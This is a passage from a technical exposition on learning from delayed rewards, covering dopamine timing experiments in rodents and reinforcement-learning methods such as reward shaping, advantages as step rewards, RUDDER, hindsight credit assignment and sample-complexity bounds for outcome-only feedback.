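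The theory also implies that a cue for a reward can lower dopamine if the reward is further away than the animal expected. *Nucleus Accumbens Dopamine Encodes the Trace Period during Appetitive Pavlovian Conditioning* (Wanat, Garcia-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in rats. One 5-second sound led to a food pellet after a silent gap of 5 seconds, and another led to the same reward after 55 seconds. In well-trained rats, dopamine rose in response to the first sound and fell in response to the second. The pellet itself caused a larger dopamine response after the long gap.

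The fall makes sense given the timing of the trials. Trials were only 5 to 15 seconds apart, and the two sounds were equally common. Just before a sound, a rat could expect to wait an average of (10 + 60)/2 = 35 seconds from the start of the sound to the next pellet. The first sound cut this wait to 10 seconds. The second raised it to 60, so it was worse than expected even though it signaled food. The rats had evidently learned this, since they checked the food tray more often as the long gap went on. The result fits a TD error well, but Wanat and colleagues recorded dopamine only after 24 sessions of training, so it is little evidence of how the rats first learned the cues' values.

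### Separating delay from frequency

In most experiments on cues, the food arrives as the cue ends. Lengthening the cue from 10 seconds to 40, with one pellet each time, makes the animal wait four times as long and cuts the rate of reward during the cue to a quarter. Animals respond less to the longer cue, but either the longer wait or the lower rate could be the reason.

Austen and Sanderson (2019), in *Delay of Reinforcement Versus Rate of Reinforcement in Pavlovian Conditioning*, separated delay from rate by delivering food partway through the cue. They trained 64 mice and counted how often the mice put their heads into the food tray before the pellet arrived. Each mouse received a 40-second cue with food after 10 seconds, and a longer cue with food after either 10 or 40 seconds.

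| Length of cue | Delay before food | Pellets per minute of cue | Responses before food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 10 s | 1.5 | High |
| 70 s | 10 s | 0.86 | High |
| 160 s | 10 s | 0.38 | High |
| 70 s | 40 s | 0.86 | Lower |
| 160 s | 40 s | 0.38 | Lower |

The mice responded less when the delay was longer, even at the same rate of reward, but a fourfold difference in rate had no detectable effect on responding when the delay was the same. Mice were still learning about the cue after they had eaten, so the lack of a rate effect can't be explained by their ignoring the rest of it. When Austen and Sanderson used two 80-second cues that both brought a pellet after 10 seconds, the mice responded more to the one that brought a second pellet after 40 seconds.

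By contrast, mice in the same researchers' earlier work had responded equally to two cues with different delays to food. A 40-second cue always led to food, while a 10-second cue led to food only a quarter of the time, so both gave one pellet per 40 seconds of cue. The short cue's lower reliability may have cancelled out the advantage of its shorter delay. Austen and Sanderson don't have a single theory that explains both sets of results.

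### The time between rewards

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) varied the time between rewards instead of the time from cue to reward. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. The researchers considered a mouse to have learned when it began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water came. The total times below are the number of tone-reward pairings multiplied by the time between them.

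| Gap between trials | Pairings needed to learn | Approximate total time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 s | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 s | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 s | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 s | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

When the gap between pairings of tone and reward was 30 to 600 seconds, mice needed about an hour and a half of training, however many pairings that included. Removing nine out of every ten rewards did not slow learning, because the mice learned ten times as much from each remaining reward. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 pairings with a 60-second gap and 3.6 with a 600-second gap. The rule failed with a 3,600-second gap, where it predicted learning in 1.3 pairings but the mice took 3.6.

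How much mice learn from each reward depends on the time between rewards, not between tones. When Burke and colleagues kept the tones 60 seconds apart but rewarded only half of them, the mice learned after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. Halving the rewards doubled the average time between them and roughly doubled what the mice learned from each. However, the mice licked less at the end of training, so unreliable rewards still weakened the final behaviour.

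These results are a serious problem for any account in which learning depends on the number of pairings. In the simplest TD model, the tone's value rises by the same amount after seven pairings, whether they take seven minutes or seven hours. A modeller could make the learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, but nothing in TD learning explains why it should be. Burke and colleagues also tried a version in which the waiting period acquires value, which makes a widely spaced tone more surprising. That version still needed more total training time as the gaps between pairings grew.

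They favour a model from their own laboratory called ANCCR, in which the animal looks back from each reward and asks how often the cue came before it. The animal then uses Bayes' rule to turn the answer into a prediction of how often reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward)/P(cue)

The calculation makes sense only if all its terms cover the same period. If that period is an hour, an animal rewarded every minute updates P(cue | reward) 60 times, so each update should count for about a sixtieth. If it is rewarded every ten minutes, it updates 6 times, and each update should count for about a sixth. The amount learned per reward is therefore proportional to the time between rewards.

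The dips in dopamine also developed later than the standard TD account predicts. If the tone's value drives both signals, dopamine should start to dip after a missing reward at about the same point in training as it starts to rise after the tone, or even earlier. In the mice that received rewards half the time, the rise appeared after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and the dip after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified TD model, in which animals learn a reward's timing later than its connection with the cue, might explain this.

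The experiment used a simple tone and a reward that came almost at once, and the animals had no action to learn. It doesn't show that practice is useless for learning a skill. Burke and colleagues suggest that repetition matters more when an animal has to make fine distinctions or precise movements. The experiment also didn't test whether wider spacing helps an animal learn which of its actions earned a reward 30 seconds later.

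One experiment with mice varied the spacing of rewards while keeping their number per hour the same. One group received six rewards a minute apart and then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. Another received six rewards spread over the whole hour. After about 40 trials, the first group licked 1.7 times per second in response to a tone, and the second licked 3.7 times per second.

When rewards are evenly spaced, though, the interval between them determines their frequency, and changing the delay can change both. If trials are 60 seconds apart and an experimenter lengthens the delay from 1 second to 60, the time between rewards roughly doubles. By Burke and colleagues' rule, the animal should then learn more from each reward, which could hide part of the harm done by the delay. In experiments where rats can press a lever at any time, those that learn slowly press less, so they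 earn fewer rewards at longer intervals. Rats can also press again during the delay, so food may arrive only a few seconds after their latest press, even when the press that earned it was 20 seconds earlier.

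## Turning delayed reward into immediate reward

A cue that predicts food gives a rat something to learn from before the food arrives. A designer can similarly help a program by scoring each action immediately instead of making the program wait for a later reward. If the scores are right, a learner that considers only the immediate score does as well as one that looks ahead.

In the two-state example, "take" in state A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "invest" gives 0 and leads to state B, where "collect" gives 5 and "waste" gives −5. With no discounting, the best policy's action values are 1 for "take", 5 for "invest", 5 for "collect" and −5 for "waste". A myopic learner that receives these values as scores will invest and then collect. It will do the same if it receives the best policy's advantages, which are −4, 0, 0 and −10. The designer can add the same amount to every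 action's score in a state without changing what the learner chooses, because only the order of the scores matters.

A designer who already knows the best policy's action values doesn't need a learner, so in practice the scores used as immediate rewards have to come from a weaker source, such as a rough guess at the values, a mediocre policy, a record of past returns or a person watching the learner.

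### How advantages add up

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove an identity that connects scores for single steps with whole returns. It is now known as the *performance difference lemma*. Let J be a policy's average return from the start of an episode, and let A_old(s, a) be the advantage of an action under an old policy. With γ = 1, the gain from switching to a new policy is

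J(new) − J(old) = E[A_old(s₁, a₁) + A_old(s₂, a₂) + … + A_old(s_H, a_H)]

where the average is over trajectories of the new policy. The proof takes three steps:

1. On average, A_old(sₜ, aₜ) equals rₜ + V_old(sₜ₊₁) − V_old(sₜ).
2. In the sum over an episode, the value of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel.
3. What remains is the new policy's return minus V_old(s₁), and the average of V_old(s₁) is J(old).

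With discounting, the advantage at step t has a weight of γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose the old policy takes the 1 in A and would act at random in B. Its values are 1 for A and 0 for B, so the advantages are 0 for "take", −1 for "invest", 5 for "collect" and −5 for "waste". The advantages of a new policy that invests and collects are −1 and 5, which add up to 4, the true improvement from 1 to 5. But a myopic learner using these scores would still choose "take", because "invest" scores −1 immediately and the 5 comes only in B.

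The lemma also guarantees that a myopic learner, which picks the action with the highest advantage in every state, does at least as well as the old policy. Advantages average to 0 under the old policy, so the highest advantage in any state is at least 0, and so is every term in the sum. The earlier guarantee for DAgger follows from the same lemma, with the expert's policy as the old one.

The average in the lemma covers the states the new policy visits, but a learner normally has data from the states its current policy visits. In the example, the current policy never reaches B, so its data don't show the advantage of 5 there. Kakade and Langford show how severe this problem can be with a row of states in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. With 50 states, a learner that acts at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to first reach the goal, and until then a policy-gradient method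 has nothing to learn from.

Their remedy is to start episodes from states spread widely across the environment and to move the policy only part of the way towards the better-looking actions at each update. The remaining shortfall then depends on the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often training does. The starting states therefore have to include the places where a good policy would go, but they don't have to resemble the task's usual starting states.

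### Potential-based shaping

Adding rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can easily go wrong. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and added a reward for moving towards it. The program learned to ride in circles, collecting the extra reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state a number, Φ(s), called its *potential*, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

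F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the learner gains reward when it moves to a state of higher potential and loses the same amount when it moves back, so returning to the same state adds nothing overall. Over an episode, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel, as the values do in the lemma. If the potential at the end is 0, the total return changes by −Φ(s₁), whatever the learner does. The same holds from any later state, so every action value in state s falls by Φ(s) and the best action doesn't change.

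Potentials of 5 for both A and B, and 0 at the end, change the two-state example as follows:

| Action | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take | 1 | 0 − 5 | −4 |
| Invest | 0 | 5 − 5 | 0 |
| Collect | 5 | 0 − 5 | 0 |
| Waste | −5 | 0 − 5 | −10 |

A myopic learner now makes the right choice in both states. The new rewards equal the best policy's advantages, as they always do on average when the potentials are that policy's values. But to know that A is worth 5, the designer had to work out that B is worth 5 and that investing leads there, which amounts to solving the delayed problem before the learner starts.

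A rough guess at the potentials can be good enough. Here, a myopic learner invests whenever the potential of B is more than 1. In general, if every potential is within e of the true value, the myopic choice is right wherever the best action beats the others by more than 2γe. When the actions are closer than that, small losses can accumulate. Kakade and Langford quote a limit of 2γe/(1 − γ) on the total loss. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.1, the limit is 19.8, nearly 200 times e.

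The guarantee of Ng and colleagues holds only for a learner that counts later rewards. Suppose "collect" gives a reward of 0.5 instead of 5, so "take" is the better choice, but the designer sets the potential of B to 2 and that of A to 0. "Invest" now gives 2, and "collect" gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5. A learner that adds these rewards gets 0.5, which is less than the 1 from "take", so it correctly chooses "take". A myopic learner compares only the immediate rewards, 2 for "invest" and 1 for "take", and chooses "invest".

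The potentials of the endings also matter, because they can change which choice gives the most reward. In the original example, suppose the designer sets the potential to 5 for the ending that follows "take" and 0 for the other endings. "Take" then gives a total reward of 1 + 5 − 5 = 1, while investing and collecting gives 0, so even a learner that looks ahead will choose "take".

An earlier section mentioned a bonus of more than 1 for investing. For a bonus of 2 to fit the formula, the designer has to take the 2 back in B, whatever the learner does there. If the 2 is not taken back, the bonus is still harmless in the original example, where investing is already the best choice, but it would be harmful if "collect" gave a reward of 0.5. Ng and colleagues proved that a designer who knows nothing else about the MDP can rely only on potential-based bonuses. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation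 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by identifying every change to the rewards that preserves the best policies in a given task.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a robotics project that used good potentials to learn directly on hardware with a discount factor of 0. In the main test, on a cart with a pole hinged to it, the researchers used values they had computed in a simulation as the potentials. When those values were too inaccurate, the researchers had to raise the discount factor so that the learner could correct for the errors by looking further ahead.

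Shaping adds no information that couldn't have been included in the learner's initial estimates. Wiewiora (2003) proved that a Q-learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that receives the original rewards but uses the potentials as its initial estimates. Suppose one learner receives the original reward of 1 for "take" and starts with an estimate of 5, while another receives the shaped reward of −4 and starts with an estimate of 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first estimate moves to 3 and the second to −2. Both fall by 2, so the gap between them remains 5. Good potentials therefore give the Q-learner a head start, and it gradually replaces them with what it learns from experience.

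In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko extended the guarantee to potentials that change during training, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*. A learner could therefore use its latest estimate of V as the potential. The shaped reward is then rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the TD error. An actor–critic learner with λ = 0 already works this way. Its critic estimates later reward, and it updates its policy as a bandit learner would, using one immediate score per action.

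### Any policy's advantages, but not its action values

If the designer has a mediocre policy instead of a guess at the values, that policy's advantages can serve as rewards for each step. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that a learner that maximizes the total of these rewards finds the best policy for the original task, however poor the mediocre policy is. By the performance difference lemma, this total equals, on average, the learner's return minus the mediocre policy's return, which the learner can't change.

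The result is also a case of potential-based shaping. If each state's potential is its value under the mediocre policy, the shaped reward for an action is, on average, its advantage under that policy. For a learner that looks ahead, shaping with any potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so using any policy's advantages as rewards does too.

The policy's action values are not safe in this way, as Jia and colleagues show with a two-step problem. The learner can go left to a room where it chooses a reward of 1 or 0, or right to a room where it chooses 2/3 or 1/2. The mediocre policy goes left and always picks the smaller reward. The table gives the totals for a learner that picks the larger reward in either room.

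| Route | Actual return | Total of action values | Total of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

A learner that maximizes the total of the action values goes right and loses 1/3. The action value of going right is 1/2, because the mediocre policy would collect 1/2 in that room. The learner then collects 2/3 there, so the total includes both 1/2 and 2/3, although the learner receives only the 2/3. The advantage in the room is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6, which is only the improvement over the 1/2 already credited at the first step.

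Adding up action values can mislead a learner, even when the values are those of the best policy. If "collect" paid 0.6 in the two-state example, "take" would be the right choice, but investing and then collecting would score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, against 1 for "take".

A myopic learner doesn't add up rewards over successive steps. Within one state, action values and advantages differ by the same amount for every action, so they rank the actions identically. In the example with the rooms, both favour going right at the first step, by 1/2 to 0, so a myopic learner makes the wrong choice with either. The theorem of Jia and colleagues therefore makes a mediocre policy's advantages a safe reward for a learner that looks ahead, but the learner still has to look ahead.

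A designer can estimate the advantages by putting the learner in a given state, trying an action, letting the mediocre policy finish the episode, and averaging the results over many attempts. Errors in these estimates can cause a loss that grows in proportion to the horizon and also depends on how well the data cover the states that other policies might visit. Step scores for language models, covered in a later section, often come from estimates of this kind.

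### When one step of lookahead is enough

A myopic learner can still do well with a poor policy's advantages if they rank the right action highest. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a myopic learner of this kind, which treats all later choices as random, and found it was enough in about two-thirds of their tasks.

In the other tasks, the learner can try every sequence of actions for several steps and then act at random. If it has M actions, searches k steps and needs m random episodes to judge each sequence, every decision takes Mᵏ × m episodes. With 18 actions and m = 100, that is 1,800 episodes for a one-step search and 583,200 for a three-step search. Laidlaw and colleagues' effective horizon is a single number that accounts for both the search and the episodes needed to average out the noise.

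The learner can also replace random play with a better policy. In the two-state example, random play makes B worth 0, so the myopic learner takes the 1 in A, but it also learns to collect in B. If it recalculates the advantages for this improved policy, B is worth 5 and "invest" is worth 4 more than taking the 1. Each round gets at least one more step right, working backwards from the end of the episode, so with exact advantages in every state the learner needs at most H rounds. This turns a delayed problem into a series of immediate ones, provided that the learner has data from states like B that its current policy avoids.

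### Paying each step the change in a prediction

RUDDER, a method from Arjona-Medina and colleagues, uses the learner's past episodes to identify which steps should get credit for the reward. It does this with a *long short-term memory* (LSTM) network, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and can store information from earlier steps.

1. The network learns to predict an episode's total return from the part of the trajectory it has read so far.
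2. Each step receives the change in the prediction from the step before as its reward.
3. If the last prediction differs from the actual return, an extra reward at the end makes up the difference.

The new rewards always add up to the actual return, so the best policy stays the same even when the predictions are poor. If the predictions are perfect, the rewards after any step average 0, because each prediction already includes all the reward the learner can expect. The actions in each state then have the same order by average immediate reward as by action value, so the learner only has to keep running averages, as in a bandit.

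The action values are those of the current policy. If the learner acts at random in B, the predicted return after investing is 0, so the reward is 0 for "invest" and 5 for "collect". Once the learner always collects, the predicted return after investing rises to 5, so the reward is 5 for "invest" and 0 for "collect". A myopic learner with these rewards would therefore choose "take" at first, as it would with exact action values for a poor policy.

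If the final state contains a running total of the reward, the network can also learn to predict the return from that total alone, ignoring the actions that produced it. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues give the network the differences between successive states. In video games, for example, the input is the current frame and its change from the previous one.

"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" compares RUDDER with other methods on small tasks with adjustable delays. In The Choice, the first action determines the expected reward, but random events along the way also affect the total, which the learner receives at the end. In Trace-Back, the right first two moves lose 50 immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any other first two moves earn 50 immediately. The table gives the number of episodes each method needed, averaged over 100 trials.

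| Task | Delay in steps | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces | Best shaping method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Choice | 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 | Not tested |
| The Choice | 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 | Not tested |
| The Choice | 30 | 3,667 | 41,922 | 305,894 | Not tested |
| Trace-Back | 6 | 996 | Not tested | 14,720 | 4,036 |
| Trace-Back | 10 | 1,186 | Not tested | 44,017 | 10,982 |
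| Trace-Back | 20 | 1,049 | Not tested | 186,874 | 35,852 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed as the delay grew, while the other methods became much slower. The shaping methods took their potentials from RUDDER's redistributed rewards, so they might have learned faster with better potentials.

The gains were more modest on 52 Atari games, where Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared PPO with and without RUDDER. Adding RUDDER sped up learning in 32 games and gave a higher final score in 29, while PPO alone scored higher in the other 23. The improvement was clearest in four games picked for their long delays, including Bowling, where RUDDER moved the reward to the actions that steer the ball. RUDDER's network read at most 500 frames at a time, so it couldn't connect events further apart. The researchers also warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards, and that RUDDER may not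 help when rewards aren't delayed.

### Is TD learning exponentially slow?

Arjona-Medina and colleagues also argue that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay. Their proof assumes that all estimates start at 0, the only reward comes at the end, and the learning rate α is below 1. Under these conditions, the first update to the state d steps before a reward of 1 is αᵈ. With α = 0.1 and d = 10, that is 10⁻¹⁰, matching the earlier table for a chain of states.

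Later updates are much larger than the first, so a tiny first update doesn't mean that learning takes exponentially many updates. In that chain, the state ten steps before the reward reaches half its true value after 97 episodes, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the distance. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite a result that, for a learner that always follows the same path with a fixed α, the time grows faster than the square of the delay, which they distinguish from exponential growth. The time grows more slowly in the chain because it has no noise. With noisy rewards, the learner needs a smaller α to average them out, which increases the time, about d/α.

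TD learning does become exponentially slow if the learner keeps plain averages, with α equal to 1/n at the nth update. A plain average gives too much weight to old targets, computed before the reward had affected them. In the earlier comparison with coin tosses, the estimate at distance d is still the probability of at least d heads, but the nth toss now lands heads with probability 1/n. The expected number of heads after n tosses is therefore 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of n. This number takes 12,367 tosses to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20.

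The learning times in the experiments don't look exponential either. If they were, each extra ten steps of delay would multiply the learning time by the same factor. For Q-learning on The Choice, going from 10 steps to 20 multiplied it by 2.6, but going from 20 to 30 multiplied it by only 1.8. On Trace-Back, the learning time grew roughly with the square of the delay, which is still much worse than RUDDER's nearly constant time.

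### Judging actions in hindsight

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed another way to assign credit in 2019, called *hindsight credit assignment*. Instead of predicting what will follow an action, the learner looks back from a later state and estimates how likely it is that it took the action, given that it ended up there. Write h(a | s, s′) for this probability. The learner multiplies each later reward by

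h(a | s, s′)/π(a | s)

where s′ is the state in which the reward arrived. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is how much more likely the learner is to reach s′ after action a than under its usual mixture of actions. A ratio of 1 means that the action made no difference to whether the learner got there.

Suppose the learner in the two-state example invests half the time and always collects. It reaches B only by investing, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for "invest" and 0 for "take". Half of all episodes bring a later reward of 5, so the estimates are 0 + 0.5 × 2 × 5 = 5 for "invest" and 1 + 0.5 × 0 × 5 = 1 for "take". Both are correct, and the learner used every episode to evaluate both actions, including the one it didn't choose.

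The method helps most when later rewards are noisy and don't depend on the action. In the earlier example of a 100-step episode, judging the first action by whole returns took 100 times as many episodes as judging it by its own reward. With exact hindsight probabilities, the ratio for every later reward is 1, so these rewards add the same amount to both estimates and their noise cancels in the comparison.

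However, the learner has to estimate these probabilities from experience, and errors in the estimates cause it to misassign credit. If the state includes the entire history, it also records which action the learner took, so h is always 1 or 0. The learner then can't use h to identify later rewards that the action didn't affect, and the method loses its advantage over ordinary returns.

### People who score actions as they watch

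A person can also supply the immediate scores. In Knox and Stone's TAMER system, a trainer watches a program act and presses buttons to show approval or disapproval. TAMER learns to predict the trainer's response to each action and picks the action with the best predicted response, without adding up future responses. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer already considers where an action is likely to lead. On this view, a person's feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward, so a myopic learner can use it directly.

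Their later experiments with different discount factors supported myopic learning in tasks that end when the learner reaches a goal. Trainers tended to give more approval than disapproval, so a learner that valued future feedback highly could gain by never finishing. For example, if a loop contains three moves that earn +1 and one that earns −1, each lap is worth 2. The feedback was useful for choosing between actions in one state, but adding it up over many states could reward the learner for avoiding the goal. True advantages under the best policy could not cause this problem, because none of them is above 0.

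MacGlashan and colleagues tested the comparison with advantage more directly in 2017, by asking people to train a virtual dog. People who had seen the dog improve gave the same behaviour more positive feedback than people who had seen the dog get worse. A reward that depends only on the state and the action would not change with the dog's earlier behaviour, but an advantage does, because it measures an action against what the learner usually does. Treating feedback as an advantage also explains why trainers tend to stop praising a good action once the learner does it every time.

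## How much more data a single final score requires

Scoring every action in a long proof or on a production line takes a lot of work, because the trainer has to check each step. A single score at the end takes much less work to collect, but the learner may need more episodes to make up for the missing detail. To measure how many more, we first have to separate out the episodes a learner needs because it makes decisions in sequence, since it needs those even with an accurate reward at every step.

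### Sequences with a reward at every step

The combination lock opens only after H correct choices in a row, each between two options. The reward is 1 when the lock opens and 0 at every other step. For H = 30, a blind search through the 2ᴴ sequences needs about half a billion episodes for a 50% chance of success.

Now suppose that a wrong choice visibly jams the lock until the next episode. The learner can repeat the choices that have worked and guess at the first unsolved position. Each failure rules out one of the 30 wrong choices, so the lock opens by the 31st episode at the latest. The rewards are the same as before. The learner does better because it can see the lock's state and remember where each choice leads.

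Zhang and colleagues prove that learning can be almost this cheap in general. An earlier section gave their result as a bound on regret, but it also limits the number of episodes a learner needs to find a policy within ε of the best. With S states, A actions and a total reward between 0 and 1 in each episode, this number is of order

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

apart from logarithmic factors. The first term is again the unavoidable cost of a contextual bandit of the same size, and it is the larger of the two once ε is below 1/S.

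Jiang and Agarwal conjectured in 2018 that the number of episodes must grow in proportion to H. Wang and colleagues refuted this in 2020, but their algorithm takes exponentially long to run. For the best fast algorithm under the same assumption about rewards, the number of episodes still included a term that grew with H^(3/2). With 100 states, 4 actions, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.01, that term comes to about 13 billion episodes, while the two terms above come to 4 million each, leaving out constants and logarithms. In 2022 Zhang, Ji and Du removed even the logarithm of H, but the number of episodes in their result grows faster with the numbers of states and actions.

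The limit on total reward makes the comparison with a bandit fair, because otherwise longer episodes could also offer more reward. The proof also relies heavily on this limit. As an episode unfolds, chance events move the expected return up and down. However many steps there are, the variances of these movements add up to the variance of the final return, which is at most 1/4 for a quantity between 0 and 1. The effects of the learner's estimation errors depend on these variances, so their total doesn't grow in proportion to H.

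The result also assumes that actions have the same effects at every step. If the effects change from step to step, the learner has H sets of rules to learn, and the number of episodes needed grows by a factor of H. Finally, the bound is useful only if the number of states is manageable. The lock that visibly jams has 32 states: 30 positions, "jammed" and "open". If the learner can't see whether the lock has jammed, the state has to record every choice so far, which results in more than a billion states.

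A myopic learner would still fail at the lock, where both choices at the first position have an immediate reward of 0. The algorithm of Zhang and colleagues therefore passes value backwards from later steps:

1. It estimates each action's average reward and where the action leads.
2. It adds a bonus to the value of each action, which is larger for actions with little data.
3. It works backwards from the last step with the Bellman equation, so a bonus at a late step raises the value of every earlier action that leads there.
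4. It follows the highest values for an episode and then updates its estimates.

In step 3, raising a later value can shrink an earlier bonus, because the size of the bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies. If the bonus shrank too much, the learner could undervalue a route it ought to explore. Zhang and colleagues choose the constants in the bonus so that raising a later value never lowers an earlier value.

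### Recovering step rewards from totals

The lock's learner sees every reward separately, but the pupil in the exam from the first section sees only a total. Suppose the exam has twenty true-or-false questions and the pupil can retake it as often as necessary. With ticks and crosses, one attempt reveals all the answers. With only the total, the pupil can change one answer at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. The first attempt and 19 changes reveal 19 answers, and the pupil can then work out the last one from the first total, so 20 attempts are enough. There are over a million ways to fill in the paper, but only twenty unknown answers, and every total gives some information about all of them.

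Jia and colleagues use the same idea on a fixed collection of trajectories, each labelled with its total reward, R. The designer chooses a class of candidate reward functions r̂(s, a) and finds the one that minimizes

the sum over trajectories of (r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + r̂(s_H, a_H) − R)²

This is ordinary least squares. The designer fits r̂ on half of the data, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards in the other half, and then runs any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

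Individual fitted rewards can be wrong. For example, in a two-step problem, adding 1 to every first-step reward and subtracting 1 from every second-step reward leaves all the totals unchanged. This error is harmless because it doesn't change any policy's return. Other errors can be harmful because they might cancel in the recorded trajectories but not in those of a new policy, which combines the same steps differently.

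Jia and colleagues show that the Markov property limits this danger. Suppose two routes lead into a state and two lead out of it, and the data contain all four combinations. Let e₁ and e₂ be the summed errors in r̂ on the routes in, and g₁ and g₂ those on the routes out. If the fitted totals are correct, then e₁ + g₁, e₁ + g₂, e₂ + g₁ and e₂ + g₂ are all zero. So e₁ = e₂ and g₁ = g₂, and r̂ still gives the correct total for a policy that uses the four combinations in other proportions. The data mix the routes because what happens after a state doesn't depend on how the learner reached it.

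The full proof applies this reasoning at every step, with errors that are small instead of zero. If the error on the way into some state varied a lot between routes, the fitted totals would be wrong whenever a trajectory passed through that state. Since the totals fit well, such states must be rare in the data, and therefore fairly rare under any policy that the data cover.

"Cover" has an exact meaning here. For each state-action pair at each step, take the ratio of how often the new policy reaches it to how often the data do, and let C be the largest of these ratios. If a pupil answers at random, each correct answer turns up in half of the papers, so C = 2 for the policy of answering everything correctly. A comparison of whole trajectories gives a much larger number, because the perfect paper turns up only once in 1,048,576 random attempts. Earlier analyses of learning from totals often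 depended on a ratio of this second kind. With n trajectories, N candidate reward functions and a total reward between 0 and 1, Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's estimated return by order

H^(3/2) × √(C log(N/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the smaller ratio, C, appears.

This doesn't help the method if the state contains the whole history. A language model that writes one word fragment at a time is an example, since its state is all the text so far. Only one route leads to each state, so the data can't combine one route into a state with a different route's continuation, and C is as large as the ratio for whole trajectories. The theorem is more useful for a robot, which can reach the same position in many ways.

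The designer also fixes r̂ before the learner chooses a policy, and the learner may choose one that exploits errors in r̂. The simple version of the method therefore needs data covering every policy the learner might choose. A *pessimistic* version evaluates each policy using rewards that fit the data but are unfavourable to that policy. It needs data covering only the best policy, because errors can no longer make a poorly covered policy look good.

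### One extra factor of the horizon

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determine how many trajectories are needed to learn from a final score, up to logarithmic factors. They assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns go up to H. Their pessimistic algorithm needs order H⁴C/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy. They also prove that every algorithm needs order H⁴/ε² in the worst case, even when C is at most 2. When each step's reward is observed, the corresponding lower bound is H³/ε².

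These formulas look worse than those of Zhang and colleagues partly because ε is now on a scale that goes up to H. Getting within 10% of the maximum return in a 100-step problem means setting ε to 10. Ignoring constants, the formulas then give a million trajectories for final scores and 10,000 for step scores.

In Ren and Xie's hard case there is one state at each step, with two actions, and every action leads to the same next state. The learner has nothing to explore and no transitions to learn. A rough calculation for a problem of this kind gives the same rate:

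1. The final score only has to lie between 0 and H and equal the return on average. It could be H with some probability and 0 otherwise, like an unreliable pass-or-fail mark, which gives it a standard deviation of about H/2.
2. With n trajectories, half of them using each action at a given step, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of about H/√n. The learner can't reliably detect a smaller difference than this.
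3. If the two actions differ by about this much at every step, the learner chooses wrongly at a fixed fraction of the H steps. It loses order H × H/√n = H²/√n in total.
4. Setting this loss equal to ε gives n = H⁴/ε².

A separate score for each step has a standard deviation of at most 1/2, so the same calculation gives a loss of order H/√n and n = H²/ε². In this problem, step scores reduce the data needed by a factor of H². The gap of one factor of H comes from comparing each kind of feedback on its own worst problem. In the worst problem for step scores, the learner also has to find out where actions lead.

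The amount of data required also depends heavily on noise in the final score. If that score is the sum of H independent step scores, its standard deviation is about √H/2, and n falls to order H³/ε². A designer who can make the final score less noisy may not need to split it into step scores.

Sometimes the data record only which of two trajectories a person preferred. The usual model of such choices, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that the probability of preferring the better trajectory depends on the difference between the two returns. For comparison data, Ren and Xie find the same dependence on H and C, but the number of trajectories needed is also multiplied by a factor that can grow exponentially with the range of possible returns. In one version of the model, a trajectory whose return is higher by 10 is preferred in 99.995% of comparisons, and one whose return is higher by 12 is preferred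 in 99.999%, so it takes a very large number of comparisons to distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 12.

### Exploring with only totals

Learners that collect their own data face another problem. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two steps. The first step pays the same whatever the learner does, and at the second step it has two options. The learner considers two explanations of the totals it sees:

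| Explanation | First step | Second step, option 1 | Second step, option 2 | Total with option 1 | Total with option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| False | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

Both explanations predict 0.39 for option 2. A learner that has tried only option 2 can therefore settle on the false explanation, which fits its data perfectly. That explanation predicts 0.38 for option 1, so the learner keeps choosing option 2 and never sees the total from option 1 that would correct the error.

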